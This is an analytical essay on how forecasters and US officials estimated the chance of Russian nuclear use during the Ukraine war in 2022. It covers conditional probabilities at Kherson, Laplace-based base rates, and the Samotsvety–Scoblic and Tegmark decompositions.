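Encirclement would have made nuclear use more likely, so the chance of use if it happened must be higher than the overall chance. The law of total probability shows how much higher. It divides the future into cases that cannot overlap, works out the chance of the event in each, and adds the results. With E for encirclement and U for nuclear use:

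P(U) = P(E) × P(U if E) + P(not E) × P(U if not E)

Suppose encirclement had a 20% chance, and nuclear use had a 50% chance with an encirclement and a 2% chance without one. The unconditional probability of nuclear use is then 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.116, or 11.6%. Only the 50% comes from the officials. The published accounts give no official estimate of how likely an encirclement was, so the table shows results for several values. The last column shows the results if nuclear use without an encirclement had a 5% chance.

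| Chance of encirclement | Unconditional chance of use, if 2% without encirclement | Unconditional chance of use, if 5% without encirclement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| 30% | 16.4% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 26.0% | 27.5% |

In early October, most public forecasts for the rest of 2022 were around 6% or 7%. In the 2% column, these correspond to an encirclement chance of 8% to 10%. The Swift Centre's forecast of 9%, which ran to the end of April 2023, corresponds to about 15%. Someone who thought the Russian army would probably get out of Kherson in time could therefore have accepted both the secret 50% estimate and the public single-digit forecasts.

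Hahn (2024), in *An Armageddon for NATO Expansion*, thinks that Russian forces were never in danger of encirclement at Kherson or anywhere else. If so, the first row of the table is the correct one. Hahn is a fierce critic of Western policy who distrusts the whole story, and Sciutto's sources saw it differently. One recalled "increasing signs that Russian lines could collapse", with tens of thousands of troops potentially vulnerable. But even if Hahn is right, 50% could still be a sound estimate of the chance of nuclear use if Russian forces had been encircled.

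Other remarks by officials make more sense if the 50 percent estimate is read as conditional. In February 2025 Sullivan described the intelligence community's warning as "not overwhelming, but a genuine material risk" (Mounk 2025, *Jake Sullivan on National Security*). *China dissuaded Putin from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine* (Petrenko 2025) quotes Blinken defending the administration's worry "even if the probability went from 5 to 15 per cent". Blinken may have chosen those numbers only as an illustration, but neither man seems to be describing a 50% risk, and both could be describing an unconditional risk of 10% or 15%.

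The estimate may have jumped from 10% to 50% partly because the question changed. In 112.ua's version, the 5% to 10% was the general risk of nuclear use, and only the 50% depended on a Russian collapse. If so, the overall risk could have risen by far less than a factor of five. For example, if encirclement had a 17% chance, a conditional risk of 50% would be compatible with an overall risk of 10%.

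The formula does not remove every disagreement, however. The Swift Centre's highest conditional forecast was 5.5%, for the 30 days after a hypothetical Ukrainian capture of Chaplynka, on the approach to Crimea. The officials' figure for a collapse that threatened Crimea was 50%, about nine times as high. Some of the difference is justified, because Ukraine might have taken Chaplynka in a slow advance that left the Russian army intact, and because the Swift Centre's forecast covered only 30 days.

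Whether the US officials and the Swift Centre's panel disagreed depends on what the officials' condition covered. The panel gave Ukraine a 44% chance of taking Chaplynka by April. If the condition was as broad as that, and the panel was right about the fighting, the formula gives 23%, more than twice the panel's own forecast. The two estimates are easy to reconcile if the 50% applied only to the encirclement of 30,000 men. If it applied to any serious threat to Crimea, the two groups disagreed about how Putin would respond.

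### What the secret intelligence added

In early October, the public forecasters did not know about the intercepted conversations. Even after Biden's remark about Armageddon, Fortune (2022) reported that it was unclear whether he was referring to a new assessment.

On 2 November, The New York Times and CNN first reported on a National Intelligence Council document that described senior Russian officers discussing when and how Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon. The council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, had circulated the document within the administration in mid-October, according to the Arms Control Association.

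In *US officials divided over new intelligence suggesting Russian military discussed scenarios*, Bertrand, Lillis and Cohen report that people who had read the document described it as analysis, not raw intelligence, and said that its authors did not have high confidence in it and that its sourcing was "not robust". Officials did not believe that Putin had taken part in the discussions. Some thought the document might have taken the conversations out of context. Others were alarmed by how frustrated the generals sounded about their losses, and feared they would become desperate.

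This is hard to reconcile with Woodward, who describes the intelligence behind the 50% as coming from the best sources and methods. In the passages Garrow quotes, it showed that Putin himself was "seriously considering" using a tactical weapon. Perhaps there were two sets of intelligence, since Woodward's assessment dates from late September and the council's document from mid-October. If there was only one, Woodward's sources made it sound much stronger than CNN's did. The type of source is also uncertain. Garrow notes that the book refers to a human source inside the Kremlin before the invasion, but elsewhere uses phrases that suggest intercepted communications.

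If 10% and 50% were answers to the same question, the odds rose from 1:9 to 1:1. To justify that increase, the new evidence had to be nine times as likely if Russia was going to use a nuclear weapon as if it was not. Generals' talk of nuclear use is not obviously that strong as evidence. Officers in a nuclear-armed state plan for nuclear war as part of their job, and Russia's would have had particular reason to do so while losing ground. If such talk was only twice as likely when Russia was going to use the weapon, it should have raised the estimate from 10% to about 18%.

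The analysts may have had good reasons to go further. The speakers' rank and exact words would matter, and one speaker was apparently Surovikin, who commanded Russia's forces in Ukraine. Sciutto's sources also stress that their alarm came from a mix of events, analysis and new intelligence. *All the President's Men* (Outlook India, 2025), another extract from Woodward's book, reports that Sullivan often found "false precision" in the agencies' numbers but did not feel he could dismiss this one.

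One of Sciutto's officials admitted that the United States might have missed the preparations for an attack with one or a few very low-yield weapons, so the official statements that no warheads were moving did not rule out such preparations.

Officials probably learned more from the intelligence about what Russia might do after a collapse than about how likely a collapse was. The officers at Wiesbaden were better placed than the public to judge that likelihood, but anyone could follow the front line on a map and see that the Kherson garrison had a wide river behind it.

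### The calls to Moscow and the retreat

Biden told Sullivan to "get on the line with the Russians", and sent Putin a message warning of "catastrophic consequences". On 21 October Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called Shoigu. In Woodward's account, Austin said that the United States knew Russia was considering nuclear use and would reconsider its limits on arms for Ukraine if Russia went ahead. He added that China, India, Turkey and Israel would isolate Russia. The Pentagon's public statement mentioned only "the importance of maintaining lines of communication" (Bugos, 2022, *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*).

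General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, spoke to his Russian counterpart three days later. Blinken raised the same concerns with Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and Sullivan had his own channel to two of Putin's advisers.

Washington also asked other governments to help, especially China and India. Sullivan said they were "all sufficiently freaked out" that they "went to Putin" (The Dartmouth Review's *Jake Sullivan on American Strategy*). Blinken said the United States had reason to believe that China told Russia, "Don't go there." One official quoted by Sciutto thought these approaches may have influenced Moscow, but conceded, "I can't demonstrate this positively."

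On 9 November Russia announced that it was leaving Kherson. Some 30,000 men crossed the Dnipro over three nights, according to The National Security Desk's *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026). The essay is alarmed and rather speculative, but useful on the sequence of events. Surovikin, the general whom American intelligence had reportedly overheard discussing nuclear weapons, had recommended the retreat.

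Burns met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Ankara on 14 November to warn against nuclear use. The meeting came too late to affect what happened at Kherson, because Russia no longer had a garrison on the west bank that could be surrounded, but it may have helped to deter Russia later in the war.

The wider version of the condition, a collapse of Russian lines that opened the way to Crimea, remained possible. Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive was supposed to drive towards Melitopol and cut Russian supply lines, but it failed within months.

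### Self-negating forecasts and untested conditions

A self-negating forecast becomes less likely to come true because people act on it. If engineers tell a town that its dam has an even chance of bursting, and the town drains the reservoir, the dam's survival does not show that the engineers were wrong. Forecasts by intelligence agencies are especially prone to this because they go to people who can change the outcome.

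Responses to the 50% estimate could have reduced the risk of nuclear use. The warnings to Moscow could have made nuclear use less likely after an encirclement, or Washington could have made an encirclement less likely by restraining Ukraine.

Garrow believes that Washington held Ukraine back. He quotes Biden telling Sullivan that "too much success is nukes", and takes this as the reason American arms arrived so slowly. Sullivan denies it, and told The Dartmouth that weapons kept flowing "at a huge scale". 112.ua reports that the American officers at Wiesbaden recommended continuing the southern offensive. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 19, 2025* (2025) attributes the Russian retreat to Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply routes that summer. The National Security Desk finds no evidence of a secret deal to let the troops escape, and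 thinks the Ukrainians advanced slowly because they feared a trap.

The evidence that the warnings worked comes mostly from the officials who gave them, who would naturally like to think they prevented a nuclear strike. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, regards Russia's nuclear threats over the war as choreographed and hollow. If that is right, there may have been little for the warnings to prevent, and Russia's behaviour at Kherson is consistent with either explanation.

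It is unclear whether the analysts' 50% estimate already allowed for American warnings. If it did, the calls to Moscow should not have changed the figure much. If it assumed no warnings, the risk after the calls may have been well below 50% even in an encirclement. The public forecasters had to allow for everything governments might do, including actions they would take only because of secret intelligence. An alarming secret estimate and a low public forecast could therefore both have been reasonable, partly because the estimate prompted precautions that made the forecast more accurate.

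The estimate remains untested mainly because its condition was never met. Ukraine never surrounded the garrison at Kherson, so the fact that Russia used no nuclear weapon there is as compatible with a 5% chance of use after an encirclement as with a 90% chance.

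## Base rates for an event that has not happened since 1945

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the present case. This is difficult for nuclear war because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Counting only the years since then gives a base rate of zero, and hardly anyone thinks the risk is zero.

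### Laplace's rule of succession

A common way around the problem is a formula named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened S times in T trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is:

chance = (S + 1) / (T + 2)

Before the first trial, the formula treats every possible chance of the event, from 0% to 100%, as equally plausible. Each trial without the event makes the high values less plausible, and the formula gives the average of all the values, weighted by their remaining plausibility. This is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without it, so the estimate never reaches zero.

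Nuño Sempere used the formula in March 2022, when Samotsvety was estimating the risk of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. He treated each year since 1953 as a trial. With 69 trials and no exchange, the formula gives a chance of 1/71, or 1.4%, for the next year, which is about 0.12% a month. He then halved it, noting in his code that "Laplace tends to overestimate stuff". The result, 0.06% a month, is close to the whole group's estimate of 0.067%.

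The halving was crude, but there was a good reason to lower the figure. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that the formula gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance of happening in the first trial, which here means an even chance of nuclear war in the first year. If we instead start from a chance of 1 in k, the same mathematics gives an estimate of 1/(69 + k) after 69 peaceful years. Starting from 1 in 21 gives 1/90, or 1.1%. Reaching Sempere's halved figure requires starting from about 1 in 73. That is a reasonable view of the early Cold War, but it is a judgment and does not come from the record.

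### Years, crises and close calls

Sempere's code labels 1953 as the first year of Russian nuclear weapons, although the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Adding those four years barely changes the base rate, but starting the count much later would make a real difference.

| First year counted from | Reason for starting there | Years without a Russia–NATO nuclear exchange, to 2022 | Chance per year |
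|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | First Soviet atomic test | 73 | 1.3% |
| 1953 | Sempere's choice | 69 | 1.4% |
| 1991 | End of the Soviet Union | 31 | 3.0% |
| 2014 | Russia's annexation of Crimea | 8 | 10% |

The estimate rises as the record gets shorter, because the imaginary trial in which the event happened carries more weight. Samotsvety's forecasters thought the world had become safer since the Cold War, but a forecaster who left out the Cold War years for that reason would get an estimate twice as high.

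The estimate can also depend on the unit of time, though only slightly when the record is long and the forecast is short. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as a single trial gives a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade, but treating it as ten yearly trials gives 48%. They instead start from an assumption that does not depend on the unit. After T years without the event, the chance of no event in the next t years is then T/(T + t). For Sempere's 69 years, this gives a 1.43% chance of nuclear war in the next year, compared with 1.41% from the original formula.

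Luisa Rodríguez's *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Rethink Priorities, 2019) counts one nuclear war in the 74 years since the invention of the bomb, or about 1.4% a year. This matches Sempere's figure by coincidence, because her one event was the bombing of Japan, while his was the imaginary one that Laplace's formula adds.

Rodríguez put little trust in her count, mainly because the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1945 and had no retaliation to fear. She was drawing on *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), which adds that the risk in any year depends on that year's politics. The paper also gives two reasons to think the count is too low: there have been several near misses, and a large nuclear war would have left few people to count it.

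Another method is to count crises instead of years. Baum and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Martin Hellman, who listed three events that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962: the Cuban crisis itself, a threat by President Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and NATO's plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. From these he estimated a rate of 0.06 events a year and a one-in-three chance that an event would grow into a full crisis, or roughly one such crisis every 50 years.

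No record shows how often these crises lead to nuclear use, so Hellman assumed a chance of 10% to 50%, and used the same range for the chance that nuclear use would escalate to full-scale war. His numbers imply an annual probability of 0.2% to 1% for nuclear use and 0.02% to 0.5% for full-scale war. Baum and colleagues point out that even the part of the estimate based on history is uncertain, since with slightly different luck there might have been one event or five.

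A third option is to count close calls, such as false alarms of a missile attack. One reader of Scoblic's critique of the March forecast thought it absurd to put the risk as low as 0.1%, given how unreliable warning systems are. Another reader replied with a calculation based on a list of 16 close calls since 1953. None had led to a nuclear detonation, so Laplace's formula gives a 1/18 chance that the next one will. The same formula gives a 17/71 chance, or 24%, of a close call in a given year. Multiplying the two gives a 1.3% chance of a detonation each year. The second reader got 1.4% because they worked out 1/18 as 5.8% instead of 5.6%.

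That slip is harmless, but the number of close calls almost cancels out, which is a larger problem. With c close calls, the calculation is (c + 1)/71 × 1/(c + 2), which is Sempere's 1/71 multiplied by (c + 1)/(c + 2). That fraction is close to one unless c is very small. Five close calls would give 1.2% and 60 would give 1.4%, so the list of close calls barely changes the estimate based on 69 years without a nuclear war.

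To learn more from the close calls, a forecaster has to judge how close they came, and historians disagree about this. Baum and colleagues cite one study that found many incidents came very near to nuclear war and another that found no incident since 1945 had. Rodríguez noticed that many of the false alarms ended when officers found no other evidence of an attack, which might mean that the safeguards work. The reader who did the calculation also thought that warning systems had improved, and that a risk ten times lower than 1.4% "doesn't seem crazy".

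These base rates are all for nuclear war in general or between Russia and the West. For first use in Ukraine, a better comparison might be wars that a nuclear power lost to an enemy without nuclear weapons. The United States lost such wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan, but neither used a nuclear weapon. With no nuclear use in three wars, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance for the next such war. That is close to Samotsvety's 16% for the year from October 2022, but with only three cases, the 20% comes mostly from the rule's initial estimate of 50%.

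### Adjusting the Rodríguez estimate up or down

Rodríguez also collected other people's estimates, and these became the main reference point in the argument between Samotsvety and Scoblic. Three of them concerned the United States and Russia:

- A 2013 model of accidental war, by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, gave 0.9% a year. Its 90% range ran from 0.02% to 7%.
- A 2015 survey of 50 national security experts gave 4.72% over 20 years, or 0.24% a year.
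- Superforecasters at Good Judgment, asked in 2018, gave a 1% chance of a deadly nuclear attack by any state before 2021, and a 3% chance that such an attack would kill someone in Russia. Together these come to about 0.01% a year.

The ordinary average of the three forecasts is 0.38% a year. Their geometric mean of odds, an average that gives very low forecasts more weight, is 0.13%. Without the superforecasters' 0.01%, the geometric mean would be 0.46%, so it depends heavily on one forecast about a period that ended before the war.

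The inputs are rough in other ways. The 2013 model left out deliberate war. Errors in the survey report made it unclear whether the experts were asked about 20 years or 25. The superforecasters' figure is based on the assumption that a nuclear attack on Russia would come almost entirely from a war with the United States. Rodríguez herself called the results "deceptively precise".

In March 2022 Samotsvety thought 0.38% was too high for the years since the Cold War. It cited new de-escalation methods and lessons from close calls, and said it trusted the superforecasters most of Rodríguez's sources. Scoblic thought the risk had grown and raised the figure to 0.65%.

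Scoblic had good answers to Samotsvety's reasons. The link under "new de-escalation methods" led to an article about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. The two countries had agreed in the 1990s to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but they could re-aim them in seconds. The lessons of past close calls had to be learned by Biden and Putin, not just by historians, because the two presidents would decide whether to launch. Several arms control treaties had collapsed, and both countries were developing low-yield weapons that some experts considered more tempting to use. Sempere and his colleague Misha Yagudin replied that New START, the treaty limiting long-range weapons, had been renewed. Scoblic, who had worked on the treaty's approval in the Senate, called the renewal the bare minimum.

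His own figure was less well supported. He gave no calculation for the step from 0.38% to 0.65%, and later admitted that he had not looked into the details of Rodríguez's estimate. When Sempere and Yagudin argued for the geometric mean, he accepted that it would lower his estimate "a bit".

The two sides spent much of their argument on the base rate, which had little effect on either forecast. Scoblic was puzzled that Samotsvety called 0.38% too high and then published a forecast of 0.8% a year. Sempere and Yagudin explained that they started from 0.13% and moved up because of the war. By that account, the war had multiplied the risk by six, and they chose the size of that adjustment by judgment. Scoblic's final forecast of 1.25% started from the chance of a conventional war and did not use his base rate.

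### The argument that there is no base rate

Several specialists thought the whole search for a base rate was a mistake. Their reasoning can be set out in four premises:

1. A useful probability has to start from how often similar events have happened.
2. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and it was too different from any present crisis to count as similar.
3. Nothing else, such as a crisis or a conventional war, is similar enough to take its place.
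4. Without a common starting point, nobody can tell which of two people's estimates is better.

If all four are true, a percentage for nuclear war gives a false impression of knowledge. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk. There are no statistics to estimate the probability from, whereas an insurer who covers thousands of drivers faces risk, because past accidents show roughly how many to expect.

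Scoblic thought nuclear war was close to a textbook case. He quotes Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment with a background in quantum theory, who wrote in 2022 that nuclear use was so uncertain that he could not "even estimate the order of magnitude", meaning whether the chance was nearer to 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Nelson and Montgomery go furthest in the Brookings commentary, accepting all four premises and recommending that analysts stick to relative judgments, such as "more than yesterday", and consider how to make each path to nuclear use less attractive.

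Pavel Podvig and Seth Baum discussed the first premise in an exchange that Nelson and Montgomery recount. Baum replied that Podvig's objection about rare events applied only to probabilities based on frequencies, not to degrees of belief, which Bayesians revise as evidence comes in. Baum's co-author Robert de Neufville had made an estimate of this kind in March, a 4% chance that nuclear use would kill someone before July, or a little over 1% a month.

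Baum was right that Podvig's objection did not cover subjective estimates, but this does not show that such estimates are any good. Baum's own 2018 paper with de Neufville and Barrett lists 14 ways a nuclear war could start but gives no probability for any of them, because the numbers would need "considerable guesswork".

Nelson and Montgomery thought the Bayesian approach could help people adjust their own opinions but could not reveal the actual chance of Putin ordering a strike. They also expected subjective estimates to rise with each public threat but not to fall in response to private efforts to calm things down, because those efforts would stay out of view. The bias is plausible, but the Swift Centre's panel more than halved its forecast during October, so estimates could also fall.

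Sempere and Yagudin rejected the third premise, that nuclear war was a case of Knightian uncertainty, because a forecaster could start with Laplace's rule or with a method that splits the path to war into steps. Scoblic partly agreed about the steps. He thought it was slightly easier to estimate the chance of a conventional war and work from there, because NATO and Russia had a long history of avoiding direct combat. But he asked whether anyone had tested methods like Laplace's rule on real-world rare events, and the forecasters cited no such test in their published replies.

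A year into the war, Acton wrote that he had been wrong about the value of forecasting nuclear use, but less so about its difficulty. American policy on Ukraine already depended on assumptions about the nuclear risk, and he thought it better for officials to state them openly. For example, it would be rational to give Ukraine the weapons to try to retake Crimea if the attempt carried a 0.01% chance of Russian nuclear use, but the case would be much weaker if the chance were 10%.

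This is a strong objection to the advice to avoid numbers, because relative judgments cannot distinguish between those two situations. Acton also describes the debate during the Cuban crisis over whether to bomb the Soviet missiles. The hawks behaved as if the chance of escalation were zero. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he had replaced "probability logic" with "possibility logic", and argued that the president would not order the attack if even one bomb might reach an American city. Neither side had to say how likely escalation was, so they had no way to settle their disagreement.

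Acton supported forecasts for specific situations, such as an attack on Crimea, where he could describe how nuclear use might come about. He remained doubtful about estimates of the chance of nuclear war between NATO and Russia over the next 50 years, partly because he had not foreseen the Crimean danger. Before the invasion, he had thought the main risk was direct intervention by NATO.

### Four outcomes or seven

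If there are no useful statistics, a forecaster might list the possible outcomes and give each the same probability, which is called an ignorance prior. Sempere, Yagudin and Scoblic argued about one when discussing whether London would be hit if Russia and NATO began using nuclear weapons against each other.

Scoblic thought 50% was a reasonable starting point with so little data. Sempere and Yagudin listed four outcomes: a single accident, a conflict contained in Ukraine, a conflict contained in Europe, and further escalation to places such as London. Someone with no other information would give each a 25% chance. Scoblic asked why the list should not also include containment on one battlefield, in one region of Ukraine, or in Ukraine and its neighbors. With those three added and all outcomes still equally likely, the chance of further escalation falls to one in seven, or 14%.

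Dividing the outcomes more finely can also raise the estimate. If the forecasters had split escalation into strikes on London alone, strikes on several capitals and all-out war, three of their six outcomes would have involved escalation, for a total of 50%. Their original list also included the conflict being contained in Ukraine, which seems doubtful because the question assumed that Russia and NATO were already fighting each other with nuclear weapons. Without that outcome, each of the other three would get 33%.

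Sevilla and Erdil could solve a similar problem with units of time because a year is the same length however one divides it. Scenarios have no natural size, so there is no neutral way to divide them, and an ignorance prior depends on how the person listing them chooses to do it.

A 50% estimate is not right for every unfamiliar event. Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has criticised people who give 50% to any unprecedented event, and suggests asking them several questions at once to show the inconsistency. For example, giving nuclear war a 50% chance in each of the next ten years implies a 99.9% chance over the decade, so the same person cannot consistently also give 50% for the decade as a whole.

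Both forecasts ultimately relied on judgments about how governments would behave, rather than on ignorance. Sempere and Yagudin thought both governments would try hard to avoid a strike on London, since Britain would probably respond by striking Moscow, and the group's forecast was 18%. Scoblic thought each side would be tempted to strike before it lost its own weapons, and forecast 65%.

### The missed invasion and the 5% rule

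By October 2022, the forecasters were mindful that many of them had recently underestimated the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine.

In an April interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), de Neufville said that in January he had expected no invasion because one made no sense to him. He called this mirror imaging, which means assuming that other people see a situation as you do. He changed his mind in February as Russia moved blood supplies towards the front and took other steps that seemed excessive for a bluff. Clay Graubard did much better, putting the probability of an invasion at 62% by about 1 January, 88% at the start of February and at least 99% a few days before it began. Traders on the prediction market Insight Prediction were at 78% on the eve of the war, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), and the market's founder publicly apologised for its inaccuracy.

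A forecaster in Samotsvety's October update said that superforecasters who reviewed the failure had blamed it on "overreliance on certain base rates" and on underestimating Putin's appetite for risk. De Neufville's account supports the second explanation better than the first. He had not used a base rate, and he told 80,000 Hours that he wished he had looked for one in databases of past wars.

Graubard thought that base rates could mislead when the world changes. The two decades after the Cold War, when the United States was the only superpower, might be a poor guide to how often countries invade each other when there are several great powers. A forecaster's base rate depends on whether they include those decades.

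Having failed to predict the invasion, the Samotsvety forecaster was reluctant to give nuclear use a low probability. "I’m hesitant to make the same mistakes twice," the forecaster wrote. A colleague felt that the usual method of building up base rates was less applicable here, and cited Good Judgment Open's 5% rule for decisions that depend on one person. Putin seemed to have decided to invade almost alone, possibly based on bad information, and he might be just as badly informed about the effects of a nuclear strike.

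Both considerations pushed the October forecasts up, but nobody recorded by how much. If the three forecasters who gave less than 5% for the month had given exactly 5%, the group's combined forecast would have risen from 5.3% to 6.6%.

The rule is also flawed because it does not specify a time span. Applying it to each month separately gives 46% for a year, nearly three times Samotsvety's 16%. Applying it to the leader in Moscow every year since 1953 gives a 3% chance of reaching 2022 without a Soviet or Russian nuclear attack. The rule is a reasonable warning against claiming to know a stranger's mind, but as a minimum probability it only makes sense for decisions that a leader is seriously considering. The forecasters did not know whether Putin was seriously considering a nuclear strike.

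## From a strike in Ukraine to a nuclear war: multiplying the steps

A small nuclear weapon fired at troops in Ukraine would not have killed anybody in London or New York, so forecasters assessing the risk to those cities had to estimate how likely the war was to spread. Most of them used decomposition, which means they split the path to a wider nuclear war into steps, gave each step a probability, and multiplied the probabilities. Every probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier steps. The second, for example, is the probability of escalation given that Russia has already used a nuclear weapon.

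These forecasts differ even more than the ones for first use. Max Tegmark put the chance of an all-out nuclear war at one in six, while the Swift Centre's figures multiply to about one in 465.

### Two forecasts for a Londoner

In March 2022 Samotsvety wanted to advise people on whether to leave major cities. Eight forecasters' pooled estimates gave a 0.067% chance that Russia and NATO would fight a nuclear exchange in the next month, an 18% chance that a nuclear weapon would then hit central London, a 25% chance that a well-informed resident would fail to get out first, and a 78% chance that somebody still there would die. Multiplying these gives about 0.0024%, or 24 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours, and the group thought most people would lose more than that by leaving.

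Scoblic started a step earlier, with a conventional war between Russia and NATO, because he was 95% sure that one would come before any nuclear exchange. He put the chance of such a war at 5% within a year, noting that a 2018 battle in Syria between American troops and Russian mercenaries had not escalated. After informally asking nuclear experts, whose answers varied widely, he gave such a war a 25% chance of turning nuclear. Multiplying the two gives 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month.

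| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–NATO nuclear exchange, per month | 0.067% | 0.104% | 1.55 |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| A well-informed resident fails to escape | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| A person still in London dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| All four steps | 0.0024% | 0.037% | About 16 |

The two forecasts agree on the last step only because Scoblic asked what the step meant. He first assumed that Russia would use a single tactical weapon, which he thought would kill about 8% of the people in central London. To reach Samotsvety's 78% in an online simulator, he had to simulate a one-megaton explosion. He accepted that figure after Samotsvety explained that its estimate also covered strikes with larger weapons. If he had kept his 8%, his total would have been 38 micromorts, and the two forecasts would have seemed to agree despite large differences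 at the previous two steps.

The escape step shows the opposite problem. Scoblic took the question to be whether people could flee once nuclear war had begun in Europe and the roads were full. The forecasters were thinking of readers who would leave earlier, at agreed warning signs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Ukraine Post #8* went through the same steps and accepted both numbers, a 25% risk of being trapped for someone who left when Russia and NATO began a conventional war and 70% for someone who waited until the first nuclear weapon was used. So most of the 2.8-fold difference came from the wording. Scoblic agreed that people who left early would have a much better chance, but wondered how many readers would leave and stay away for months.

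Sempere and Yagudin replied to Scoblic that two factors explained the whole gap. Different assumptions about escape accounted for a factor of about three, and his higher base rate for nuclear war accounted for another factor of 1.5 to 3. But Scoblic's and Samotsvety's forecasts of a nuclear exchange differed by a factor of only 1.55, so a better base rate could reduce the gap by at most that factor. Dividing Scoblic's forecast of an exchange by three would have made it about half of Samotsvety's.

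With escape and the exchange both set to Samotsvety's values, Scoblic's total is still 3.6 times higher. All of the remaining difference comes from the chance that London would be hit, which is the largest factor in the table. The forecasters knew about this disagreement, since they defended their 18% elsewhere in the same reply, but they left it out of their explanation for the gap.

### Whether a nuclear war can stay limited

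An 18% chance of a strike on London implies an 82% chance that Russia and NATO, after using nuclear weapons against each other, would stop before that point. Strategists have argued since the early Cold War about whether a nuclear war can be limited in this way, often when a government proposed to build smaller weapons. Supporters of those weapons believe that leaders can escalate in small steps and stop, and that this ability makes war less likely. Opponents doubt that leaders would stop escalating.

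Scoblic had several reasons for doubt. American war plans treat command centres and political leaders as legitimate targets, and Russian doctrine calls for strikes on "administrative and political centers". London contains many such targets. A leader who expects a nuclear war anyway can also save lives on their own side by destroying enemy missiles before they launch. If the other side knows this, it has a reason to launch sooner. This can happen even when neither government wants a war. People under attack are also angry and short of time, and may not weigh each step calmly.

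He quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command and responsible for American nuclear forces, on the command's annual exercise: "It ends the same way every time." Hyten meant that it ends in global nuclear war. The remark is alarming, but it is hard to turn into a probability. In *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that war games help to identify threats and responses but do not directly give the probability of any outcome. A game usually follows one scenario, and different choices by the players might have led to a different outcome. An exercise may also be more likely to end in nuclear war if its purpose is to rehearse one.

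One of Scoblic's arguments supports a lower figure. He pointed out that if Russia wanted to strike Britain and still limit the war, it would probably choose a military target, such as the submarine base at Faslane in Scotland. Russia would then hit central London only if the attempt to limit the war failed.

At every step, Samotsvety expected governments to look for a way to avoid escalating further. Its forecasters imagined Putin using one small weapon on a military target while staying in contact with Washington. In the group's October update, one forecaster noted that leaders live in large cities, so ordering an attack on the enemy's cities puts their own lives at risk. Another expected the Russian elite to revolt if they thought their families were about to die.

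Mowshowitz thought the logic of escalation had changed since the Cold War, when both sides believed that the Soviet bloc would win a conventional war in Europe within weeks unless NATO used nuclear weapons. By 2022, NATO's conventional forces were far stronger than Russia's, so NATO had no reason to use nuclear weapons first and could answer a tactical nuclear strike with conventional weapons and complete economic isolation. Russia also had little reason to fear a surprise nuclear attack, which removed much of the pressure to launch early.

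This is a good reply to the argument about striking first, but it mostly concerns NATO's incentives. A reader of Tegmark's post observed that a country with weak conventional forces may depend more on its nuclear ones. Mowshowitz estimated a 23% chance that first use of nuclear weapons in a Russia–NATO war would lead to a strategic nuclear war, with 13 percentage points from a Western overreaction and 10 from Putin ordering a full attack and being obeyed. His final estimate was about 100 micromorts for the next month. This fell between Samotsvety's 24 and Scoblic's 370, and he was a little suspicious of himself for landing so neatly in the middle.

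Confidence that a nuclear war would stay small could itself raise the risk, because a government that believes this will take more chances. Conetta (2023), in *Tempting Armageddon*, criticised Western leaders for acting as if Russian nuclear use were both very unlikely and easy to contain.

Scoblic moved from his starting point of 50% to 65% because he found the arguments for escalation somewhat more convincing than those against it. The arguments on both sides give good reasons to reject figures near 0% or 100%, but not to prefer 65% to 18%.

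### Tegmark's one in six

In October 2022, Tegmark estimated the chance of all-out nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. He put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine at 30%, the chance that NATO would respond with a conventional attack on Russian forces at 80%, and the chance that this would escalate to all-out nuclear war at 70%. The product is 16.8%, or about one in six.

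Tegmark reached the 30% by considering how the war could end. He saw both sides escalating whenever they feared losing. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that Putin would accept defeat without using nuclear weapons first, because defeat would almost certainly lead to his overthrow and then to prison or death. He gave the West also less than a 10% chance of letting Russia keep everything it had annexed. That left a compromise or a nuclear strike, and he considered a compromise about twice as likely. He based the 80% on strong statements by NATO leaders and others, some of whom had discussed sinking Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and the 70% on the history of nuclear near misses.

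Commenters on the post raised good objections to each step. Several doubted that defeat would end Putin's rule, since Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991, crushed the uprisings that followed and stayed in power. Tegmark replied that Argentina's military government collapsed after losing the Falklands War in 1982, but said he would consider lowering his 30% estimate. One critic thought Putin's risk of losing power was about 20% if he settled for the pre-war borders and perhaps 50% if he tried to start a nuclear war with NATO. If so, fear of losing power would be a reason not to escalate.

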